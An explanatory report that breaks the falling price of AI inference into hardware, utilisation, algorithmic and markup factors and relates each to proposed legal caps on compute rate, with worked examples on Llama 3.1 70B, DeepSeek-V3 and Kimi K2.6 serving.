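# Separating hardware, algorithmic and pricing causes of falling AI inference cost

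## Token prices, operations and compute-rate caps

Inference is running a trained AI model to answer requests. The price of getting an answer of a given quality from a language model has fallen several-fold a year since OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public in November 2021. Prices have fallen because chips cost less for the same work, providers keep them busier, newer models need less arithmetic to reach the same answer, and competition has cut providers' markups. A customer who only pays the bill can ignore which of these causes is responsible, but a regulator who wants to limit AI by the amount of arithmetic it uses must separate them, because a model that needs fewer operations lets people do more under such a limit and a cheaper chip does not.

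### Tokens, operations and fixed capability

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. Providers set prices per million tokens and charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists 2026 prices of $2.50 for input and $15 for output for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Prices are much lower for open-weight models, whose weights are public so that competing companies can host them. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) gives September 2026 prices of $0.195 and $1.56 for Qwen3.5-27B.

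Both companies also discount cached input, which is text the model already processed in an earlier request. The discount is 90% for GPT-5.4 and can greatly reduce the cost of long jobs. The physics paper *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) reports that 97% of the AI input tokens used in the work were cache reads, which reduced the list-price cost from about $100,000 to about $18,000.

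The "price per token" depends on how input and output prices are weighted. For GPT-5.4, a simple average of the two is $8.75 per million tokens, while a blend of three parts input to one part output is $5.63. Studies of price trends use both conventions.

The arithmetic required for a token is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measure an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the policy literature uses "compute" for both the hardware and the amount of calculation. Manufacturers rate each chip at a peak speed in FLOP/s, which it seldom reaches in service. Executed operations are those the chip performs while serving a request, and installed capacity is the most it could perform at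 its rated speed. Utilisation is executed operations divided by installed capacity over the time paid for. A chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s that performs 2 × 10^14 operations in a second runs at 20% utilisation.

The newest models have not become steadily cheaper per token. OpenAI's leading model in late 2024, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch. The fall in price appears when capability is held fixed. To measure it, analysts pick a score on a benchmark, a standard test for models, and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date.

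### The published declines

The best-known estimate is that prices fall 10x a year, to a tenth of their level twelve months earlier. It comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article of 12 November 2024 for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The article averages input and output prices and holds the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fixed at 42. GPT-3 met that score for $60 per million tokens in November 2021, and a small open-weight Llama model met it for $0.06 three years later. At a score of 83, which no model reached before March 2023, the price had fallen about 62x in twenty months, or about 12x a year.

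In March 2025 the research institute Epoch AI applied much the same method to six benchmarks and many score thresholds, using the three-to-one blend. It found that prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. Each rate is the slope of a line fitted through the successive cheapest models, sometimes only four, and the fit affects the result a good deal. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. Calculated from those two prices, the rate is about 27x a year, while the fitted line gives 40x. Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, because their price per token is a poor guide to the price of an answer.

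*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026; first released in November 2025) dealt with that problem by pricing a complete benchmark run, including all the tokens each model used. It found that the price of reaching a given score in science and mathematics fell 5x to 10x a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The rate in software engineering was similar but much less certain. Epoch AI has since moved to the same range. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), it puts the trend "very roughly" at 5x to 10x a year and concedes that its earlier work was poor evidence for reasoning models and unusually exposed to models that had trained on the test questions. For the cheapest route to a fixed score, 5x to 10x a year is the better-supported range.

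*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that list prices across the whole market, adjusted for capability, fell about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7) from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Zhu could not establish a quality-adjusted fall in the price per completed task. Earlier studies report faster declines, partly because they track only the lowest price at a given capability. The lowest prices in Zhu's data also fell more slowly than those studies report, but over a later period and at different capability thresholds.

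### Limits on operations per second

A compute-rate cap is a proposed legal limit on how many operations per second may go into running an AI system. In his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed that governments impose hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any output of a model and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a system computes its outputs. Both are starting values that regulators could adjust.

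Aguirre's summary calls the larger number a training limit, but his definition also counts data preparation, fine-tuning and inference. It includes, recursively, the computation behind any other model whose output went into this one. Both limits apply to the companies that build or host models, not to end users. A system that exceeded either limit would be illegal until an international agreement raised the cap.

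Aguirre would start reporting duties at 10^18 FLOP/s, which he equates very roughly with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running inference, or 100 newer B200s costing about $5 million in total. The second limit, the cap, is 100 times higher, at 10^20 FLOP/s. By the same conversion, that is about 100,000 H100s, or 10,000 B200s costing around $500 million. These conversions depend on how many bits per number the chip rating assumes.

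A regulator enforcing a compute-rate cap could count executed operations or installed capacity. Aguirre defines the rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs, which counts executed operations. For a model running steadily, he approximates the rate as the total speed of the cluster that serves it. If "speed" means the manufacturer's rating, this approximation counts installed capacity instead, and for a cluster at 20% utilisation the two counts differ by a factor of five. A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would regulate the hardware more directly. Its *Article VII*, on the verification of chip use, would let an international agency restrict the FLOP/s at which chips operate, so that inspectors can tell permitted inference from forbidden training.

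Aguirre expected his caps to become less effective over time, for two reasons. The same chip performance has cost about 30% less each year, so ever smaller and cheaper clusters would reach the limits. A given performance in image recognition has also needed 2.5x less computation each year. He wrote that if this held for the most capable systems, a limit on computation would not stay useful for long.

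Cheaper chips make a compute-rate cap cheaper to reach and harder to enforce, but they don't change what an operator can do at the cap. Algorithms that need fewer operations do change it. If the operations needed for a given capability fall 2.5x a year, a fixed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would after three years permit what a limit of about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s would have permitted at the start. Aguirre proposes letting the agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. To do that, the agency would need to know how fast operations are falling at fixed capability, which a price trend doesn't directly measure. Image recognition is also weak evidence for language models.

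### The price of a task as a product

Five quantities multiply together to give the price of a task:

**price per task = tokens per task × executed operations per token × (1 ÷ utilisation) × cost per unit of rated chip capacity × markup**

An invented provider with round numbers shows how the terms fit together.

*Tokens per task.* This example counts only output tokens, and the provider's model writes 1,000 of them to answer a question. Real counts can change a lot. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million in December.

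The number of operations executed per token depends mainly on the active parameters, the model weights used to process one token. If a model executes 2 × 10^11 operations per token, a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 operations.

Chip cost per executed operation is proportional to one divided by utilisation, because the provider pays for its chips by the hour however much of their capacity it uses. At 20% utilisation, it pays for five rated operations for each one executed. An answer that takes 2 × 10^14 executed operations therefore uses 10^15 rated operations, or one second on a chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s.

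*Cost per unit of rated chip capacity* is the full cost of having the chip available, including power and housing, divided by the operations it could perform at its rated speed. A chip that costs $2 an hour in total costs about 0.056 cents a second.

*Markup* is the price charged divided by the cost of serving. With a markup of 3, the answer sells for about 0.17 cents, or $1.67 per thousand answers.

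The formula is true by definition, provided that every term describes the same model, chips and date, but it does not show why a term changed. For example, price competition may push a provider to write better serving software, which then raises utilisation and leaves the markup unchanged. Outsiders also cannot see all five terms. They can often find prices and token counts, and they can estimate operations for open-weight models and look up chip rents, but providers rarely disclose utilisation or markup. Researchers therefore measure what they can, divide it out of the price decline, and interpret the residual. The residual includes every unmeasured cause and measurement error, as well as whatever the researcher names it after. Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, interpret theirs as algorithmic progress.

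The terms also help sort the causes that people usually list. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) names three overlapping causes: less computation per answer, better hardware and price competition. Appenzeller named six: better chips, quantisation (storing numbers in fewer bits), software optimisation, smaller models, better instruction tuning after the main training, and open-weight models that hosts compete to serve. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) holds that the first four cut the energy per token, while the last two cut only the dollars per token.

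That division misclassifies instruction tuning. At a fixed benchmark score, better tuning lets a smaller model reach the threshold, which takes fewer operations. Of the six, only competition between hosts belongs wholly to the markup. Software optimisation may reduce operations or raise utilisation, depending on the technique. Quantisation doesn't fit well in any category. It leaves the number of operations about the same but lets the chip perform more of them per second, so its classification depends on the precision used to rate the chip.

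### Log shares

Because the terms multiply, the dollar savings credited to fewer operations depend on the order in which the causes are counted, even though the technology is the same. Suppose a price drops from $12 to $1, and a 3x reduction in operations is one of the causes. If the reduction is counted first, it lowers the price from $12 to $4 and accounts for $8 of the $11 saved. If it is counted last, it lowers the price from $3 to $1 and accounts for $2.

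Logarithms remove the problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A cause's log share is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the whole decline. It is the same in any base and for any order of the causes. The shares add up to 100%, although a single share can be negative or exceed 100%. In the FrontierMath case, the number of tokens fell about 8.6x, but the cost of the run fell only about 3x because each token of the newer model cost nearly three times as much. The log share is therefore almost 200% for the drop in tokens and almost minus 100% for the higher cost per token.

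Now let the invented provider's price fall 12x:

| Term | Before | After | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed operations per answer | 2 × 10^14 | 0.67 × 10^14 | 3x | 44% |
| Utilisation | 20% | 30% | 1.5x | 16% |
| Cost of a chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, per hour | $2.00 | $1.50 | 1.33x | 12% |
| Markup | 3 | 1.5 | 2x | 28% |
| Price per thousand answers | $1.67 | $0.14 | 12x | 100% |

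The first row combines tokens per task with operations per token, since only their product counts toward a cap. Its log share is log 3 ÷ log 12, or 44%. Raising the total decline to the power of the log share recovers the factor, so 12 to the power 0.44 is 3. Multiplying 12 by 0.44 gives 5.3, which is not a meaningful factor.

Suppose the provider runs right at a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. If the regulator counts executed operations, the provider could serve 500,000 answers a second before the change and 1.5 million after it, so the cap has loosened 3x. If the regulator counts installed capacity, idle time also uses up the allowance. Better utilisation then helps too, and the provider goes from 100,000 answers a second to 450,000, a loosening of 4.5x. The cheaper chips and thinner markup, worth 2.67x together, lower the price but change neither count. A regulator who took the 12x fall in price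 for the loosening would overstate it by a factor of four on the executed count. The provider could also keep serving the same number of answers and use the spare operations for a larger model or longer reasoning, so the same legal limit would permit a more capable system.

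## Fewer operations for the same answer

A regulator's count of executed operations depends on only two terms of the price formula, operations per token and tokens per task. Both have fallen at fixed capability, and developers can lower one by raising the other. Operations per token are easier to calculate because they follow almost entirely from a model's design.

### Operations per token

A language model stores its weights in large tables, arranged in layers. To process a token, it turns the token into a list of numbers and passes the list through every layer. Each active weight multiplies one number, and the product is added to a running sum. Each weight therefore requires one multiplication and one addition, so a model with P active weights does about 2P such operations for every token it reads or writes.

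Each layer also has an attention step, through which the current token draws on the text before it. For every earlier token the layer has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It compares the current token's own list, the query, with each key to find how relevant the earlier token is, then adds up the values in proportion to their relevance. If each list holds d numbers, the comparison takes about 2d operations per earlier token and the sum takes another 2d. For a model with L layers and a context of n earlier tokens, the count is roughly:

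**operations per token ≈ 2P + 4 × L × d × n**

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 70.6 billion parameters, all of them active. It has 80 layers, and d is 8,192. The formula then gives:

| Earlier tokens in the context | Operations on weights | Operations on attention | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 141 billion | 3 billion | 144 billion |
| 10,000 | 141 billion | 26 billion | 167 billion |
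| 100,000 | 141 billion | 262 billion | 403 billion |

At about 54,000 tokens of context, or some 40,000 words, attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights do. Below a few thousand tokens it adds little, so researchers often use the number of active parameters as a proxy for operations. This approximation works for short exam questions but poorly for AI agents, models that carry out long jobs in many steps and keep a growing record of their work in the context.

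### Smaller models for the same score

The most direct way to cut operations is to reach the same score with fewer weights, and developers can do that by training a small model for longer. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, write a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, as

**loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)**

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. Because the two parts add, a developer can shrink N and keep the loss steady by raising D. This stops working once the data part is close to zero, since the loss can't go below a × N^(−α) however long the training runs. Better training data and better training recipes lower the loss for the same N and D.

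Xiao and colleagues give the example of MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, which matched or beat Mistral-7B from the previous September with about 35% of the parameters. By the 2P rule, operations per token fell nearly 3x in a little over four months. The longer training also takes operations, but only once. Those operations don't count toward a limit on the rate at which a system runs, but they do count toward Aguirre's separate limit on total computation.

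Distillation also yields small models, by training them to imitate answers and worked reasoning written by a large model. Epoch AI names it as a leading reason why small models catch up with earlier large ones. But Xiao and colleagues found that models compressed by distillation or pruning (deleting weights) usually had less capability per parameter than their originals. If that held generally, distilled models would be no better than other models of their size. Their comparison dates from December 2024, though, before imitation of long reasoning became common, and it covers base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into assistants.

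A mixture-of-experts model cuts operations without cutting the number of weights it stores. In most layers, a large part of the weights is split into many blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. Applying those weights takes about 74 billion operations per token, roughly half the figure for Llama 3.1 70B, although DeepSeek-V3 stores more than nine times as many weights. All 671 billion must still be held in memory, which affects how well a provider can use its chips.

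A dense model, in which every weight works on every token, would need 1.34 trillion operations per token at DeepSeek-V3's full size, 18 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses. That ratio overstates the saving at fixed capability, because a dense model could reach the same score with far fewer than 671 billion weights. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs among open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Mixture-of-experts models made up much of the price frontier at moderate and high cost. Dense models were cheaper at the lowest accuracy, but their error rate levelled off at around 40%. The researchers suspect that an expert needs some minimum size to be useful, and that routing overhead matters more in small models. They also warn against crediting the design with the whole difference between the two groups, since the mixture-of-experts models were often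 newer and had better data and training.

The extra weights help store facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions ranging from well-known to very obscure. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the share of correct answers better than active parameters did (an R² of 0.67 against 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect fit). So a developer can give a model more knowledge without adding arithmetic per token.

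### Long contexts and stored text

Smaller models also do less arithmetic on attention, because they have fewer layers or represent each token with fewer numbers, but the attention term still grows in proportion to the length of the context. Sparse attention limits that growth by letting each token attend to only a chosen subset of the earlier text. If Llama 3.1 70B attended to 10,000 tokens out of a context of 100,000, its operations per token would fall from 403 billion to 167 billion, or 2.4x, not counting the operations needed to choose the subset. With a context of 1,000 tokens, sparse attention would save almost nothing. Epoch AI lists it among the improvements that have made tokens cheaper but does not say how much each has contributed.

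A token's keys and values stay the same once the model has computed them, so serving software stores them in a key-value cache and reuses them for every later token. With the cache, a model given a 1,000-token prompt processes about 2,000 tokens to produce a 1,000-token answer. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token, about 1.5 million tokens in all, or 750 times as many. Providers have used the cache within single requests for years, so this explains little of the recent fall in prices. Newer methods that compress the cache mainly save memory and memory traffic, which affects how fully a chip is used.

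Prompt caching, which providers began to sell in 2024, extends the same idea across requests. An agent sends nearly the same text again at every step, and the provider keeps the keys and values from the previous step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the tokens and spending of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

| | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
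|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, low reasoning effort | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| Spending, low reasoning effort | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |
| Tokens, maximum effort | 3.1% | 94.4% | 2.5% |
| Spending, maximum effort | 12.3% | 37.6% | 50.0% |

The shares imply that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one. At that ratio, the same work without caching would have cost 3.4x as much at low effort and 4.4x as much at maximum effort. Caching reduces computation by more than it reduces cost. Only the fresh input and the output pass through the weights, so caching cuts the operations that use the weights by a factor of about 10 at low effort and 18 at maximum effort. Total operations fall somewhat less, because new tokens still attend to the cached text.

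In this case, price understates how much more a fixed number of operations can do. Published price trends also mostly miss the effect. Gundlach and colleagues left cached tokens out of their science benchmark, where there were few. In software engineering, where cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost, they applied current cache prices to the whole period because they had no historical ones. Zhu's index uses list prices before any caching discount.

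### Counting parameters at a fixed score

Because companies publish the size of open-weight models, researchers can measure part of the fall in operations without using prices. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues grouped models by their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, and tracked the smallest number of active parameters that reached each level. That number fell over time, though at very different rates for high-scoring and low-scoring models. They also tracked the price per parameter, which fell relatively little among the high-scoring models. If both trends are right, prices for high-scoring models fell mostly because the models used fewer active parameters, and only a little because each parameter became cheaper to serve.

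The authors called the post a work in progress, and the split is rough. Their definition of price per parameter divides by total parameters, which makes the two causes harder to separate for mixture-of-experts models. Parameter counts also measure operations per token, and a small reasoning model can match a larger one by writing a much longer answer, so extra tokens may offset part of a fall in active parameters. The post's main estimates are based on prices instead, as is the figure of about 3x a year for algorithmic progress in *The Price of Progress*.

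The best-known count of this kind is the "densing law" of Xiao and colleagues. They define a model's capability density as

**density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters**

where the effective number is the size that a reference model would need to reach the same test score. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. To find the effective size, they trained a family of small reference models and fitted the loss formula to them. They then used well-trained open models to link loss to scores on five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. Running the two fits backwards turns any score into an effective size.

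Across 29 open-weight base models, the highest density at each date doubled about every 3.3 months, which is about 12x a year. The version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for that version, which works out at 10.8x a year.

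Tsinghua University presents the fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level models as a consequence of the law. The price fell from $20 per million tokens at the end of 2022 to about 1/266 of that by August 2024. But density that doubles every 3.5 months grows only about 52x in those twenty months. Even if that growth passed fully into prices, other causes would have to account for the remaining factor of 5.

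The 10.8x annual rate is probably too high for operations as well. The law follows the record holder at each date, so it describes the best small models and is a poor guide to typical ones. The largest reference model had 0.8 billion parameters, so effective sizes in the tens or hundreds of billions are long extrapolations. Xiao and colleagues note that the rate depends on the tests and the reference models.

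The measured growth in density depends heavily on the tests. Li ran a similar comparison on factual recall, using 100 open-weight models with known release dates. If density had grown at the published rate, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, which Li could not distinguish from zero. Li argues that better training can pack reasoning and other skills into fewer weights, but that an arbitrary fact, such as the year a small university opened, takes up a certain number of bits however good the training is. A mixture-of-experts model can still use fewer operations for fact-heavy work, because it leaves most of its stored facts idle on any one token, but that reduction comes from a change in design and doesn't shrink the number of weights.

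Benchmark-specific training inflates the counts further. Training a small model on questions that repeat or closely resemble a public test raises its score but improves little else, so the model appears to do the same work with fewer operations. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their scores suggest, and that models below some size are probably too small to be strong general agents, however well distilled.

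Zhu's price index gives a sense of how large this error is. Zhu fitted a single capability score for each of 782 models to 4,605 benchmark results, then measured how posted prices changed from month to month at equal capability. Ten benchmarks tie older and newer models to the same scale. Zhu could test nine of them, and six gave different results for models of different release years even after allowing for capability, as one would expect if newer models had trained on the questions. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of models but reduced the estimated price decline. Prices fell 40% to 59% a year with all ten benchmarks, depending on how Zhu handled measurement error, and 29% to 32% without the six.

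Besides contamination, other differences between models from different years could explain the slowdown, which is within the margin of error under Zhu's main method. Zhu measured prices, but contamination would also affect a count of operations at a fixed benchmark score, probably more so when the count relies on a single test.

Prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year, and half of the index's total decline came in February and September 2025, when strong and inexpensive new models appeared. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. This timing is consistent with progress coming from better models rather than from cheaper serving of old ones. But we would see the same pattern if providers kept the savings on old models, and Gundlach and colleagues note that companies with proprietary models rarely change a model's price after launch.

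### Tokens per task

The number of tokens in an answer used to depend mostly on the question, but a reasoning model can score higher by working longer on the same question. OpenAI's launch chart for o1, which Epoch AI discusses, showed the score on a mathematics competition test rising from about 20% to about 80% as the computation per answer increased roughly 100x. Estimating the number of operations behind a score therefore requires knowing how long the model was allowed to think.

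The computation that models use per task has risen greatly since reasoning models arrived. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that some of the rise comes from models taking on larger tasks, not from using more computation on the same task. Only the extra computation on the same task belongs in a comparison at fixed capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on the best model at each date rose 3x to 18x a year, as models grew and their answers lengthened. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of the run constant.

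After one model sets a record score, later models tend to reach that score with fewer tokens. The clearest example is Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, in which GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score with less than an eighth of the output tokens. Developers can train models to reason more concisely, as Epoch AI says Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Models can also now do more reasoning within a single token, so they need to write fewer steps. That ability may require larger models, which would offset some of the saving by using more operations per token.

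OpenAI publishes neither model's size, so the amount of arithmetic the newer model saved is unknown. If the two models use the same number of operations per token, the arithmetic fell 8.6x in eight months, or about 25x a year. If operations per token rose as much as the price per token, it fell only about 3x, or roughly 5x a year. If part of the price increase came from a higher markup, the answer is somewhere between the two. The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one pair of models, which Epoch AI chose to illustrate a point.

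In *The Plunging Price of Thought*, published by Epoch AI on 28 September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman give a broader estimate. They estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen 13x a year since 2023, somewhat faster than the 5x to 10x in earlier work. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they tracked the cheapest model at each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and puzzle games, and counted the tokens it used. OpenAI's o3 reached the 81% level on GPQA-Diamond at $0.30 per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did so at $0.0004 per question.

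That example is much steeper than the average. Across the five benchmarks, the cost of reaching a given score fell 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it and 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75x and just under 5x a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors match it. Any such premium is markup, so the steep early decline is poor evidence for a fall in operations.

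Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task but got no clear answer, and a revised version of the paper withdrew the first version's result. The method multiplies each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. Depending on the months and the statistical window, the price at equal capability fell 38% a year, rose 36% or more than doubled, and each estimate is compatible with no change. The main problem is that the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months, covering two thirds of the observations. If a model became more concise after launch, these data would not show the improvement.

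Zhu's result doesn't contradict the 13x estimate, because Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach a given score in the Epoch AI study. The studies also differ in the customers they consider. Emberson and Roodman assume a customer who always switches to the cheapest model, which few real customers do, while Zhu's index covers the range of models on sale. The switching customer is the better guide for a compute-rate cap, since an operator at the legal limit has every reason to switch to the model that uses the fewest operations per answer. That model may not be the one with the lowest price.

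## More output from the same chips

A model that needs more arithmetic can still be cheaper to serve, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Engineers have found many ways to shorten the wait, so the same chips now produce more tokens from the same model. Most of these techniques don't change the number of operations executed, and a few increase it.

### Prefill and decode

Serving a request has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt together and fills the key-value cache. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

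The chip stores the model's weights in memory next to the processor and must copy them to the processor before multiplying with them. In prefill, one copy of the weights serves thousands of tokens, so copying takes little time compared with the arithmetic. In decode, the chip copies the weights and the key-value cache at every step to produce only one token per request, so copying takes much longer than the arithmetic. Arithmetic speed therefore limits prefill, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, limits decode.

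Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) turns this into a simple rule:

**time for a stage = the larger of compute time and data-movement time**

Taking the larger of the two works better than adding them because a chip can load the weights for the next layer while it calculates the current one. The rule leaves out the time chips spend exchanging results with each other and the fixed delays in starting each step. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, an earlier and more detailed model, counts both separately. Combining results across a server of H100 chips, for example, takes at least 30 microseconds, however little data they share. Those delays matter most when a provider wants to give each user very fast answers.

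### A rack serving Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI applied the rule to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot AI with 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The hardware is a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips with a rated speed of 720 PFLOP/s (7.2 × 10^17 operations a second) on four-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, slightly more than the averages of about 6,000 and 800 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

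By the 2P rule, each input token takes 64 billion operations on the weights. A prompt of 8,000 tokens takes 5.1 × 10^14 operations, or 0.7 milliseconds (ms) at the rack's rated speed, and attention brings the total to about 1 ms. A batch of B requests therefore takes about B ms. For a large batch, moving data takes much less time than this. The weights fill 500 gigabytes at four bits each, and the rack reads them once per batch, in about 0.9 ms. Writing the key-value cache to memory adds only 0.0005 ms per request.

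In decode, the rack reads the 500 gigabytes again for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 ms in all. It also reads each request's cache at every step, which adds 0.5 ms per request over the whole answer. The arithmetic takes 0.5 ms per request. With 100 requests, decoding would take 918 ms, and the processors would be doing arithmetic for 50 ms of that time.

A provider can overlap the two stages, so that the processors work on new prompts while memory feeds the answers already under way. The time to complete a batch then becomes:

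**time per batch = the larger of 1.5 × B ms (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5 × B ms (data movement)**

The two are equal at about 870 requests. Before any losses, the formula gives:

| Requests in the batch | Arithmetic | Data movement | Output tokens per second | Processors busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 16% |
| 400 | 600 ms | 1,069 ms | 374,000 | 56% |
| 870 | 1,305 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 100% |
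| 1,740 | 2,610 ms | 1,739 ms | 667,000 | 100% |

Beyond 870 requests, a larger batch produces no more output and makes each user wait longer. This crossover is uncertain because Epoch AI also gives 0.3 ms for the decode arithmetic in one place, which would move it to about 1,090 requests. Prompt length matters more. With 25,000 input tokens, the crossover falls to 130 requests because attention takes more arithmetic as the context grows.

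To estimate how far real racks fall short of their ratings, Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture. The runs come from InferenceX, a public benchmark that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis updates continuously. In the best fit, the chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and each step has a fixed delay of 5 ms. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time spent moving data between chips. Including these losses lowers the full model's estimate for the rack from 640,000 to about 400,000 output tokens a second.

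Dividing 720 PFLOP/s by that rate gives 1.8 trillion rated operations per output token. Each output token comes with eight input tokens, and processing all nine takes 0.58 trillion operations on the weights. Attention adds roughly 0.2 trillion, for a total of about 0.8 trillion and a utilisation of about 45%. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI assumes attention runs on eight-bit numbers, which the chips process at only about half the rated speed. The common estimate of 2P operations per token, or 64 billion, is 1/28 of the rated figure.

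Even 45% looks high for a typical service. Before fitting, Epoch AI's model overestimated the speed of the test runs by 5x on average. The error was smaller for the faster runs, but the fastest used far fewer chips than a full rack. For Kimi K2.5 on this type of rack, with the same request lengths, SemiAnalysis reports a peak of 12,587 tokens a second per chip, or about 906,000 for 72 chips. That figure probably includes input tokens, because the rack couldn't produce that many output tokens even at its full rated speed, and SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* gives costs per million total tokens. In that case the rack produced about 100,000 output tokens a second, which is about 7 trillion operations of rated capacity per output token and a utilisation of about 11%.

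Longer prompts lower the output much further. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could write 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, a 40-fold drop for prompts 16 times as long. These estimates treat every prompt as new text. Agents mostly resend text that the provider has already cached, so the loss in practice should be smaller.

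### Keeping the processors busy

Batching, the oldest way to raise utilisation, spreads each read of the weights over many requests. In the rack model, increasing the batch from 100 to 870 requests raises output about sixfold, although the arithmetic per token stays the same.

The drawback is that each user gets tokens more slowly. In one configuration from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut total output per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. A provider that charges more for a faster version of the same model is therefore charging partly for idle processors. The executed count per token would be the same for both versions, but the installed count would be up to 30 times higher for the fast one.

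At the extreme, a server of eight Nvidia B200 chips works for a single user. It could in theory read the active weights of GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, about 3,000 times a second at four bits per weight. Ordinary serving software is far slower because it launches thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another, and with one user per server, starting and stopping them takes longer than moving the data. TileRT, which runs the whole decode stage as one continuous kernel, reached up to 500 tokens a second with eight-bit weights, which roughly halve the theoretical limit. It can serve only one request at a time on each server. SemiAnalysis also points out that memory bandwidth grows 2x to 3x with each generation of chips, while the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved.

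The rack model overlaps prefill and decode using a technique called chunked prefill. The software cuts new prompts into pieces and processes them during decode steps, when the processors would otherwise wait for memory. With 870 requests, overlapping the two stages cuts the total time from about 2.2 seconds to about 1.3 seconds, which raises output about 1.7x with the same amount of arithmetic. The overlap works cleanly only for operations on the weights, because all requests share the weights but each has its own key-value cache. Attention has to run separately, so chunked prefill helps less with long prompts.

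Some providers instead run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and tune each group for its own bottleneck. This method, called disaggregated serving, also leaves the model's arithmetic unchanged. Providers can change the number of chips in each group as demand shifts between long prompts and long answers.

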